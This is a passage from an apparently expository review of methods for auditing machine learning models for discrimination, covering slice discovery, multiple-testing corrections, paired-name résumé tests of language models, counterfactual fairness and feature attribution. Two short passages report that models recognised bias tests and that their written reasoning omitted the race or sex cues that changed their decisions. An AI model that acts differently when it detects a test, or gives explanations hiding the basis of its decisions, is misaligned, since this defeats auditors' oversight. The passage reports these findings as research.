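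Their training algorithm looks for a group in which the members at some score level have an average outcome that differs from the prediction. It corrects those scores and repeats the search until it finds no more such groups. The search is as hard in the worst case as the one Kearns and colleagues studied. The corrections need not make the model less accurate overall.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates can result from uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts matched how often it rained in each city, even though sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. This is a good reason not to treat every gap in error rates as discrimination. But multicalibration assumes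 that the recorded outcomes are the right ones to predict, so it would not have corrected the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital risk score.

### Slice discovery in images and text

These methods need data with a column for each attribute, which collections of photographs or online comments usually lack. Slice discovery methods look for "slices", which are groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, and do not need labels for those groups.

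A typical method turns each image or text into an embedding, then groups the cases into clusters, taking the model's errors into account. *AIA²* (2026), which does this for text, joins each embedding to the model's predictions before clustering. Including the predictions lets the clusters reflect how the model behaves, and the embeddings help separate unrelated texts that got the same output.

Next, someone has to describe what the cases in a cluster have in common. The Domino method automates this with embeddings that cover both images and text, so it can compare a cluster of images with a list of candidate phrases and pick the closest phrase. *CASPER* (2026) describes another method, LADDER, which compares the average embeddings of images that the model got right and wrong, and retrieves sentences that match the difference. The auditor should then collect new cases that fit the description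 and check whether the model does worse on them.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly concerned image classification, and extends the approach to comparing language models. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for slices in toxic comment detection and asks a person whether particular comments belong to a slice.

Researchers test these methods on datasets where they already know where a model goes wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used four. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, so models tend to misclassify birds on the "wrong" background. In CelebA, the task is to label celebrities as male or female, and the known problem groups are blond men and women with heavy makeup. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add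 two handwritten digits, and the researchers made some pairs misleading or rare.

Their own method, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "heavy makeup", and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE clusters the model's errors into slices by the concepts the model predicted. The table shows what percentage of the best-matching slice belonged to the known problem group, averaged over the groups in each dataset. It gives this percentage for the slice's ten most typical images and for the whole slice.

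| Dataset | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| CelebA | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| MetaShift | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

The most typical images in a Domino slice are much more informative than the rest, so someone who looks at only ten of them could think the slice is more uniform than it is. Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE does better because it clusters only errors. Clustering only errors also makes the test easier, since they chose datasets in which many errors come from the known groups.

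CB-SLICE also found a problem that the designers of Waterbirds had not planned. The model misclassified some land birds because it got their size wrong. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" were waterbirds, so the model had learned to associate medium size with waterbirds. The background alone could not explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

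Domino labeled one slice of misclassified women in CelebA "man", and another method labeled it "native". Both labels came from models that had no part in the original decision. CB-SLICE avoids this by using the classifier's own concepts, but it can only name concepts on the list it was given. It also requires the auditor to train a concept bottleneck model or build one on top of the existing network.

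People can draw the wrong conclusion from a slice too. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detection model did badly. The researchers counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on images that fitted it was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for a method called PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

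Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a slice was easy to summarise. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the description, it was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for all slices from the two methods. This is probably because the methods select images the model got wrong. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 stop signs in snow, and a slice consists of those 20 images. A student who sees only that slice would conclude that the model fails to detect stop signs in snow, although it detects 80% of them.

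### Groups that look bad by chance

The more groups an auditor tests, the more will appear to show a disparity by chance. If the model treats 100 groups identically, testing each at the usual 5% significance level will wrongly flag about five. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged groups.

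The auditor first calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the true gap were within the permitted limit. She then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, she compares the smallest with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002, and so on. She finds the last p-value below its threshold, and flags its group and every group earlier in the list.

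In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) applied this procedure to COMPAS, using data on 6,781 defendants. They tested every combination of race, sex and age group for a false positive rate more than five points above the average, and limited the expected share of wrongly flagged groups among all those flagged to 10%. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the disparity was mainly among younger people. ProPublica, which compared defendants by race, had therefore missed a problem that affected young defendants more generally. When Cherian and Candès tested precision instead, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, for whom a high-risk label was less likely to be correct.

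How strict the correction should be depends on what happens after a group is flagged. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish formal certification of a violation, where a false accusation is the worse mistake, from early screening, where missing a problem is worse. They simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 groups. When every group's disparity was exactly at the permitted limit, their certification method wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while their most sensitive screening method did so in 90%. In another simulation, half the groups were well over the limit. The screening method found 58% of these groups, and about 16% of its flags were false alarms. The certification method found 19%, and about 4% of its flags were false alarms. A regulator could reasonably use the screening method to decide where to investigate, but would need something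 like the certification method to justify a fine.

Tang and colleagues also reanalysed COMPAS and concluded with 90% confidence that its precision was at least 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. This bound accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the records, like the one Barenstein found in ProPublica's data.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works for a fixed list of groups. If an algorithm has searched through many groups for the worst one, testing that group on the same data will almost always make it look bad. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data in half, using one half to find suspicious groups and the other to test them. To find these groups, the auditor can, for example, fit a decision tree and treat each of its branches as a group. Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each half, a drawback that matters most for small groups.

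### Faults that the data can't reveal

These methods can only find groups that appear in the test data. If a set of photographs contains no darker-skinned women, clustering will not reveal that a model fails on them. The methods also look for differences in performance within the data, so they will not detect a model that does equally badly on everyone. Johnson and colleagues, for instance, measured how much worse a model did on a slice than on all images of the same object.

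Searching for clusters of errors can miss a spurious feature that leads the model to correct answers on the test set. Suppose every X-ray of a child below puberty in the test set has a hospital tag, as in the training data that Adebayo and colleagues built, and no other X-ray does. A model that relies on the tag will classify those children correctly, leaving no errors to cluster, but it may fail at any other hospital. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) avoids depending on a test set by generating images that strongly activate the classifier. An auditor who already suspects the tag can more simply add it to other X-rays, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

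## Counterfactual tests: changing one attribute and comparing decisions

Adding a tag to an X-ray to see whether a model's answer changes is a counterfactual test. Economists used the same design to study employers long before anyone used it on models. They used it because survey data can't settle whether employers discriminate. An employer sees much more of each applicant than a researcher does, so a gap in hiring could always come from something only the employer saw.

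Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, invented job applicants to test whether employers discriminate by race. They adapted real résumés from job websites and answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four résumés to each. They randomly gave two of the four a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other two a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. They chose first names that were much more common in one group than the other in Massachusetts birth certificates. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name, and dropped names that people did not reliably associate with the expected group, such as Maurice and Jerome.

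Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to nearly 11% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

The experiment measured callbacks, not job offers, and it reached only employers who advertised in newspapers. Some of these employers may not have noticed the names.

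### Running the test on a model

An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would become suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and compare averages. A model can judge each application with no record of the others, so an auditor with black-box access can submit one application under both names and compare the two decisions directly.

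The auditor first has to choose a cue, the detail that signals the applicant's group to the model. Names are realistic, but the model can easily overlook them. A plain statement, like the sentence about religion that Arcuschin and colleagues added to loan applications, is hard to miss, but real applicants may rarely write one.

Next the auditor builds the pairs, which must match in everything except the cue. This is easy to get wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded their instructions to a set of models as a robustness check, and the change appeared to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But they had made a sampling mistake that gave the Black names weaker applications on average. When they compared the same applications under different names, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

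Some companies now have a language model write the test résumés. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, warn that a model asked to change an applicant's group may also change how qualified the applicant looks. To avoid this, they write a neutral résumé first and add a cue to the applicant's group in a separate step.

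The auditor then sends both versions to the model with the same prompt. Most researchers set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it give its most likely answer each time. Identical requests can still produce different answers, so it helps to submit some applications twice and see how often the decision changes.

Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 pairs of applications to a hiring model, and the two versions in each pair differ only in the applicant's name. In 1,890 pairs, the model makes the same decision for both versions. In 70, it accepts only the version with the white name, and in 40 it accepts only the version with the Black name. The gap in acceptance rates is (70 − 40) / 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

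McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 1,890 pairs that agree, because they affect both acceptance rates equally. If race made no difference, each of the other 110 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 110 ≈ 8.2

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004), so the auditor has good evidence of bias. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more conservative. Here that lowers the value to 7.6 and raises the p-value to about 0.006.

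The test can detect small differences because it compares the same applications under both sets of names. Suppose the auditor had put the two sets of names on different applications, and the model accepted about half of all applicants. Chance alone would then typically produce a gap of about 1.6 points between two groups of 2,000, so she could not have told a gap of 1.5 points from noise.

She should also report that the decisions differed in 5.5% of pairs. If 55 pairs had favored each group, the gap would be zero, yet the decision would still have depended on the name for one application in 18. That dependence might be unrelated to race, since a model could also change its decision when one white name replaces another. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore included a placebo condition in which every name came from the same group.

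### Audits of language models in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this procedure on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 Black-White pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. Pairs for the same job are not independent, so the researchers also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. The table gives the results for six of the models.

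| Model | Release | Share accepted | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 for Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names |
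| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | 0.67 for Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour white names significantly. Of the 13 later models, seven significantly favoured Black names after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

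Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after 2023 reversed the bias, first overshooting and then approaching neutrality. That would fit the three OpenAI models they cite, but their evidence for a change since 2023 depends on a single model from that year, and they didn't test what caused the change.

They also note that the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found in a field experiment with 108 large US companies. This comparison is misleading, because human employers call back few applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of them. Its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the employers in Boston and Chicago. None of the racial gaps in the study would come close to failing the four-fifths rule. The largest gap by sex might, because Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 5.8 points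 puts the impact ratio for men at around 0.8.

GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two versions in 12% of pairs, more than twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences nearly cancelled out. An employer using it would treat the two groups about equally on average, but many of the employer's decisions would depend on the name, which the average gap alone does not measure.

### Why the audits disagree

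*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared eight earlier audits of language models. Two found bias in favour of women and ethnic minorities, four found bias against them, and two found bias in both directions. Differences between models can't fully explain these conflicting results, because researchers disagreed even about GPT-3.5.

Counterfactual tests can reach different conclusions partly because they ask models different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models the same résumés with male or female names or pronouns. They asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. An auditor who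 asked only about hiring would have reported a bias against men and missed the lower pay offered to women.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

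However, their male and female versions differed in more than the name. The men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the original gap. The full gap is a reasonable measure of how the models treat typical applicants, but much of it comes from the adjectives used to describe them.

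The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the models' decisions. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) explicitly told six small models each candidate's sex or race and varied the advertisement. Words like "competitive" and "dominant" lowered the models' recommendations for women, and words like "collaborative" partly reversed this. The main comparison also changed the job titles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

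Lukk's own explanation is the format of the test. The study gave 14 models requests for charitable aid and asked them to rate one request at a time, rank several, or divide $10,000 among several. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests but penalised some of the same groups when ranking them. The results also depended on how obvious the test was. When the requests in a prompt were identical apart from the names, the models nearly always split the money equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. The average disparity was $121 when the requests also described different situations, so that no single prompt looked like a test.

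Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and had them rate, accept or reject, and rank applicants who differed only in name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in acceptance rates between Black and white names was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

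A null result is only useful if the test could have detected a disparity, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the rankings. They recovered 0.48 of an added disparity of 0.50, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less, which is the size in dispute. With extra data on hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty there as large as the biggest in Lukk's study, but they could not rule one out in lending or triage.

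Their results also show that comparing otherwise identical applications side by side can reveal little. The models ranked such applications equal every time, whether they differed in the race signalled by the name or just in a hobby. When the researchers asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, even when only the hobby differed. The models might therefore have tied the applications because they detected a test, or because the applications gave no reason to prefer one over the other. To get usable rankings, the researchers had to mix applicants of different quality and include each race equally often at each level of quality. Even then, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured.

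### Models that look fair in simple prompts

Vohra and Ravikiran used only minimal prompts, but a real employer's prompts would contain more detail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of adding details that an employer might include.

The researchers started with simple prompts from earlier research, in which a model judged real résumés under different names. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed between groups by up to 12%. For example, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11% when the prompt included material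 about Meta, although the instructions against discrimination had not changed. Any bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The effect was hard to predict. When given the Meta material and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, and telling them to be highly selective brought the gaps back. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted phrases such as "from all backgrounds" from Meta's description of itself, although they had suspected that these phrases were encouraging the models to favour minorities.

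In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed names and other identifying details, then added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly similar standing in the same cities. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. A college may also suggest prestige or a particular kind of education, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Better evidence is that the gap between colleges also shrank when the researchers edited the models' activations to remove information about race, which they had located using names.

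The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10% to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the candidate's apparent race or sex did, but the reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read the explanations without running the paired test would have missed the bias.

These results make it risky to generalise from a test that finds no gap with simple prompts. They are a good reason to run the test with the employer's actual prompt and to repeat it whenever the prompt changes. They don't show that today's models have gaps of 12%, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and even the richer prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

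### What else a name suggests

A name can suggest an applicant's class as well as their race. If employers thought that Lakisha came from a poorer family than Emily, they might have been discriminating by class alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan had some reason to worry about this, because for the white female names in their experiment, 92% of mothers had finished high school, compared with 84% for all white girls born in Massachusetts.

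They tested whether class explained the gap by comparing names within each combination of race and sex. If it did, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have got more callbacks. Those names tended to get fewer in all four groups, though none of the four correlations was statistically significant. A better address also did not help Black applicants more than white ones, as it might have if employers were using the names to guess at a deprived background. These results count against the class explanation but don't rule it out, because each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés and each female name on about 200, too few to give reliable callback rates for individual names.

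An auditor of a model can run many more queries with many more names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group, which stops a few unusual names from driving the result. But using more names doesn't solve the problem if most names in one group suggest a poorer background than most names in the other. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their design can't separate race from class. Auditors can reasonably claim a bias tied to distinctively Black names. To claim that the model responds to race itself, they should get a similar result from other cues, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges.

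Changing one detail can also produce an unlikely person. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman et al., 2025) gives the example of an applicant named Jamal who attended Howard University. If an auditor changes his race to white but keeps his name and college, both take on different meanings. A model may react to the unusual combination, in which case its decision would be weak evidence of how it treats the white applicants it normally evaluates. Changing the name and college too would make the applicant more plausible, but the auditor could no longer tell which change affected the decision.

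### Whether race can be changed on its own

US discrimination law relies on the same kind of comparison. In a 2020 decision on Title VII, which Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court said its test for causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race can't be treated as a single attribute. Most scholars hold that race is a social category, built up through slavery, segregation and immigration law, rather than a biological trait. If so, race partly consists of differences in where people live, which schools they attend and what others assume about them, so these can't all be held fixed while race changes.

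In one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, a researcher puts the same high school diploma on a Black and a white applicant's résumés to make them equally qualified. But American cities have neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. The researcher could name a well-known white school on both résumés, or add a test score, but each choice changes what the employer infers. In another example, a man and a woman apply for a job with identical résumés and identical skirts. If the man does worse, matching the applicants doesn't settle whether he suffered sex discrimination, because that depends on what people think employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

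Kohler-Hausmann still considers these experiments valuable. She argues that they reveal discrimination because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials should get the same response whatever their race, not because the researcher has isolated race as a cause.

A common reply is that the experiments measure the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study cause and effect. It suits résumé experiments, which change what an employer believes about an applicant's race without changing anyone's race. However, an employer who perceives an applicant as Black may also perceive the applicant's diploma differently, so researchers still have to decide what to hold fixed.

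Mossé and colleagues offer a different reply, comparing race to colour. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. It pecked because the object was crimson and also because it was red, and both explanations are true at different levels of detail. No one can make an object red without making it some particular shade, but redness can still cause the pecking. In the same way, they argue, race can be a cause even though an experimenter can change it only by changing something that makes it up, such as a name or a school. The experimenter has to state which features count as part of race, and others can then dispute the list.

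On their account, it makes sense to speak of "the effect of race" on a model only if names, colleges and other cues all move its decisions by similar amounts, just as calling an object red is a useful summary only if the bird responds to crimson and scarlet alike. Auditors can check this, and if the amounts differ, they should report the effect of each cue separately.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection weakens the usual description of the measurement more than the measurement itself. In the worked example, acceptance rates differ by 1.5 points when the names change, whatever one thinks race is. But that figure is not the total effect of race, because the auditor left everything else associated with race unchanged.

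### Proxies and counterfactual fairness

This is why a test that changes only the race on file found nothing wrong with the lending formula described earlier, which uses postcode but not race. The same can happen with a hiring model. If an employer deletes names before the model sees the résumés, swapping names has no effect, but other details may still reveal applicants' backgrounds. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested how well open-weight models could infer ethnic background from résumés without names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that they often could, and also cites research in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions. *Beyond the Name* points out that a model's ability to infer someone's background doesn't show that it uses that information.

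Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that takes proxies into account. When the auditor changes a person's race, she also changes everything that race would have affected. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ the model's decision. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every possible decision y and every alternative value a′,

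P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the chance of each decision for the person as they are, and the right side is the chance of the same decision if that person had belonged to the other group, with any resulting changes to their other features.

To calculate the right side, the auditor needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how the variables affect each other. In the lending example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the favoured area, and living there adds 0.4 to an applicant's score. Suppose each person has a housing luck number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Members of group A live in the favoured area if their number is below 0.8, and members of group B if it is below 0.2.

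An applicant from group B lives outside the favoured area. From these facts, the auditor infers that the applicant's luck number is at least 0.2. The auditor then changes the applicant's group to A, keeps her luck number the same, and recalculates her postcode. She would live in the favoured area if her number were between 0.2 and 0.8, which has a probability of 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Her expected score rises by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so the formula is not counterfactually fair, even though it ignores race.

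A model can also satisfy this definition but fail a simple swap test. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents but can't observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge that group. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary statistical model that uses both race and car colour will correct for the group's taste in cars, so the price will depend on aggression alone. Changing only the race on file would alter the price, so a swap test would report bias. Under the causal definition, changing race also changes the likely colour of the car, and the two effects on the price cancel.

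To use this definition, the auditor has to know the causal model, and data may not be enough to identify it. Suppose instead that each person has two unrelated numbers for luck, one that determines where they would live as a member of group A and one that does so for group B. This version predicts exactly the same neighbourhoods. But the applicant from group B would now have an 80% chance of living in the favoured area if she belonged to group A, so her expected score would rise by 0.32 instead of 0.30. The score of someone from group B who already lives there would fall by 0.08 on average, where the first version predicted no change. Both versions give an average rise of 0.24 for group B, and records of where people live could not show which version is right for a particular person.

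Counterfactual fairness is also very demanding. Kusner and colleagues proved that a model satisfies it if the model uses only information that the protected attribute does not affect. For race, that could exclude an applicant's school, job and postcode, leaving little information for a prediction. Sometimes a model can use these safely by correcting for race, as the insurer did, but again only if the causal model is right. Even a perfect prediction of who will default on a loan can fail the test. If prejudiced employers reject people of one race, some of them will default because they have no job, and a lender that accurately predicts this will be treating them worse because of their race. Kusner and colleagues count that as unfair because the borrowers could not control it, though a lender might reply that it still loses the money.

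Other versions of the definition allow race to influence a decision through some routes but not others. For example, an employer might be allowed to consider a relevant degree even if race affected who could get one. Someone has to decide which routes are acceptable, and these versions still assume the causal graph is known, as *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes.

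## Feature attribution: which inputs a decision is credited to

Feature attribution scores each input to a machine learning model by its contribution to an output. The auditor looks for large scores on inputs that should not matter. This requires only the model and some data to run through it, whereas testing counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how race affects everything else about a person.

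### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a loan application, imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time in random order and recalculating the model's expected output after each. An input's Shapley value is the average change when its turn comes, over all possible orders. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for input j out of n inputs:

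φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest are unknown. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs there are more than half a million such sets, so software such as SHAP usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them.

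In the lending formula, 0.4 × postcode + 0.6 × income, postcode adds 0.2 to the score on average if the two groups are the same size, because half of all applicants then live in the favoured area. Learning that an applicant lives there raises this contribution to 0.4, and learning that they live elsewhere lowers it to 0. Postcode's Shapley value is therefore +0.2 or −0.2, whatever order the inputs are revealed in. In group A, where 80% live in the favoured area, it averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.12. In group B, where 20% do, it averages −0.12. Income averages zero in both groups because their incomes are equal. Race gets zero for every applicant because revealing it never changes the output.

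Comparing every input's Shapley values between groups is more informative than checking only those for race, which would lead an auditor to clear the lender, as would the counterfactual test. An applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between their score and the average score, so the differences between groups in average Shapley values add up to the gap in average scores. Here postcode accounts for the whole gap of 0.24. An outcome audit would reveal the gap but not the input behind it. The auditor still has to judge whether postcode is a legitimate input, and in a model with hundreds of inputs the gap may be spread thinly over many of them.

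Attribution can also help when there is no gap, for example because the lender has closed it by adding 0.24 to the score of everyone in group B. The Shapley values then show two effects that cancel out, averaging +0.12 for race and −0.12 for postcode in group B.

However, the zero for race in the original formula depends on how the auditor fills in the details that are still unknown. The calculation above draws them from the whole population. In Popoola and Sheppard's version, they come only from people who share the details already revealed. Learning that an applicant belongs to group A then raises the expected contribution of postcode from 0.20 to 0.32 before anyone has looked at the postcode. If income is unrelated to race and postcode, the average scores are:

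| | Group A, whole population | Group B, whole population | Group A, similar people | Group B, similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Postcode | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Race now gets half the credit for the gap, although the lender hasn't changed anything. Both versions are valid. Drawing from the whole population shows which inputs the formula uses, while drawing from similar people shows how much each input helps predict the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that the second version can give large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs. An auditor who reports a Shapley value for race should say which version they used.

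LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model near one case. The software makes many altered copies of an applicant, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results. In the fit, a copy at distance d from the original counts in proportion to exp(−d²/σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The explanation is the set of weights in the fitted formula, which for the lending model would be about 0.4 for postcode, 0.6 for income and 0 for race. These weights describe the lending model correctly, but they are the same for every applicant, so comparing them between groups would not reveal that postcode separates the groups.

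### Influence through proxies

*Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for cases where race affects decisions only through other inputs. Its example is redlining, in which lenders ignored race but used the postcode in segregated cities. The method removes the traces of race from the data, runs the same model again, and measures how far its accuracy falls.

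To remove the traces, the auditor adjusts each of the other inputs until it has the same distribution in every group. For numbers, she moves people of the same rank in each group towards a shared middle value. If the median income is $30,000 in one group and $40,000 in the other, the person in the middle of each group gets $35,000. For categories, she changes as few entries as possible. In the lending example, she would move three in ten members of group A out of the favoured area on paper and three in ten members of group B into it. Half of each group would then be in the area, and the gap in average scores would disappear. Deleting postcode would also close the gap, but it would lose any information postcode carries about repayment that is unrelated to race.

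The auditor needs only black-box access and a dataset that records race. But she adjusts one input at a time, so combinations of inputs may still reveal race, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. A fall in accuracy is also an odd measure of bias. If living in the favoured area were unrelated to repayment, removing the traces of race would not reduce the model's accuracy, even though race had been affecting who got a loan. The auditor could therefore also record the change in the gap between groups.

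### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. The auditor sets that input to the same value for everyone in a dataset, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) describes several ways such plots can hide discrimination. For instance, if a model doesn't take race as an input, no such plot can show the effect race has through a proxy.

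Averaging can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. The lender described earlier approved 70% of younger men and older women but only 30% of older men and younger women. If there are equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average approval rate is 50% whether everyone's sex is set to female or male. The plot is flat, although changing any applicant's sex changes their chance of approval by 40 percentage points. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show these changes.

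Hansen and Loftus also object that the plots leave out the causes behind the data. They simulated 2,000 job seekers whose age and gender affected how much experience they had and whether they applied. In the simulation, 63% of one gender applied, compared with 23% of the other. For a hiring model trained on experience alone, the plot shows how interview chances vary with experience, but not that gender affected people's experience or that most of one gender never applied.

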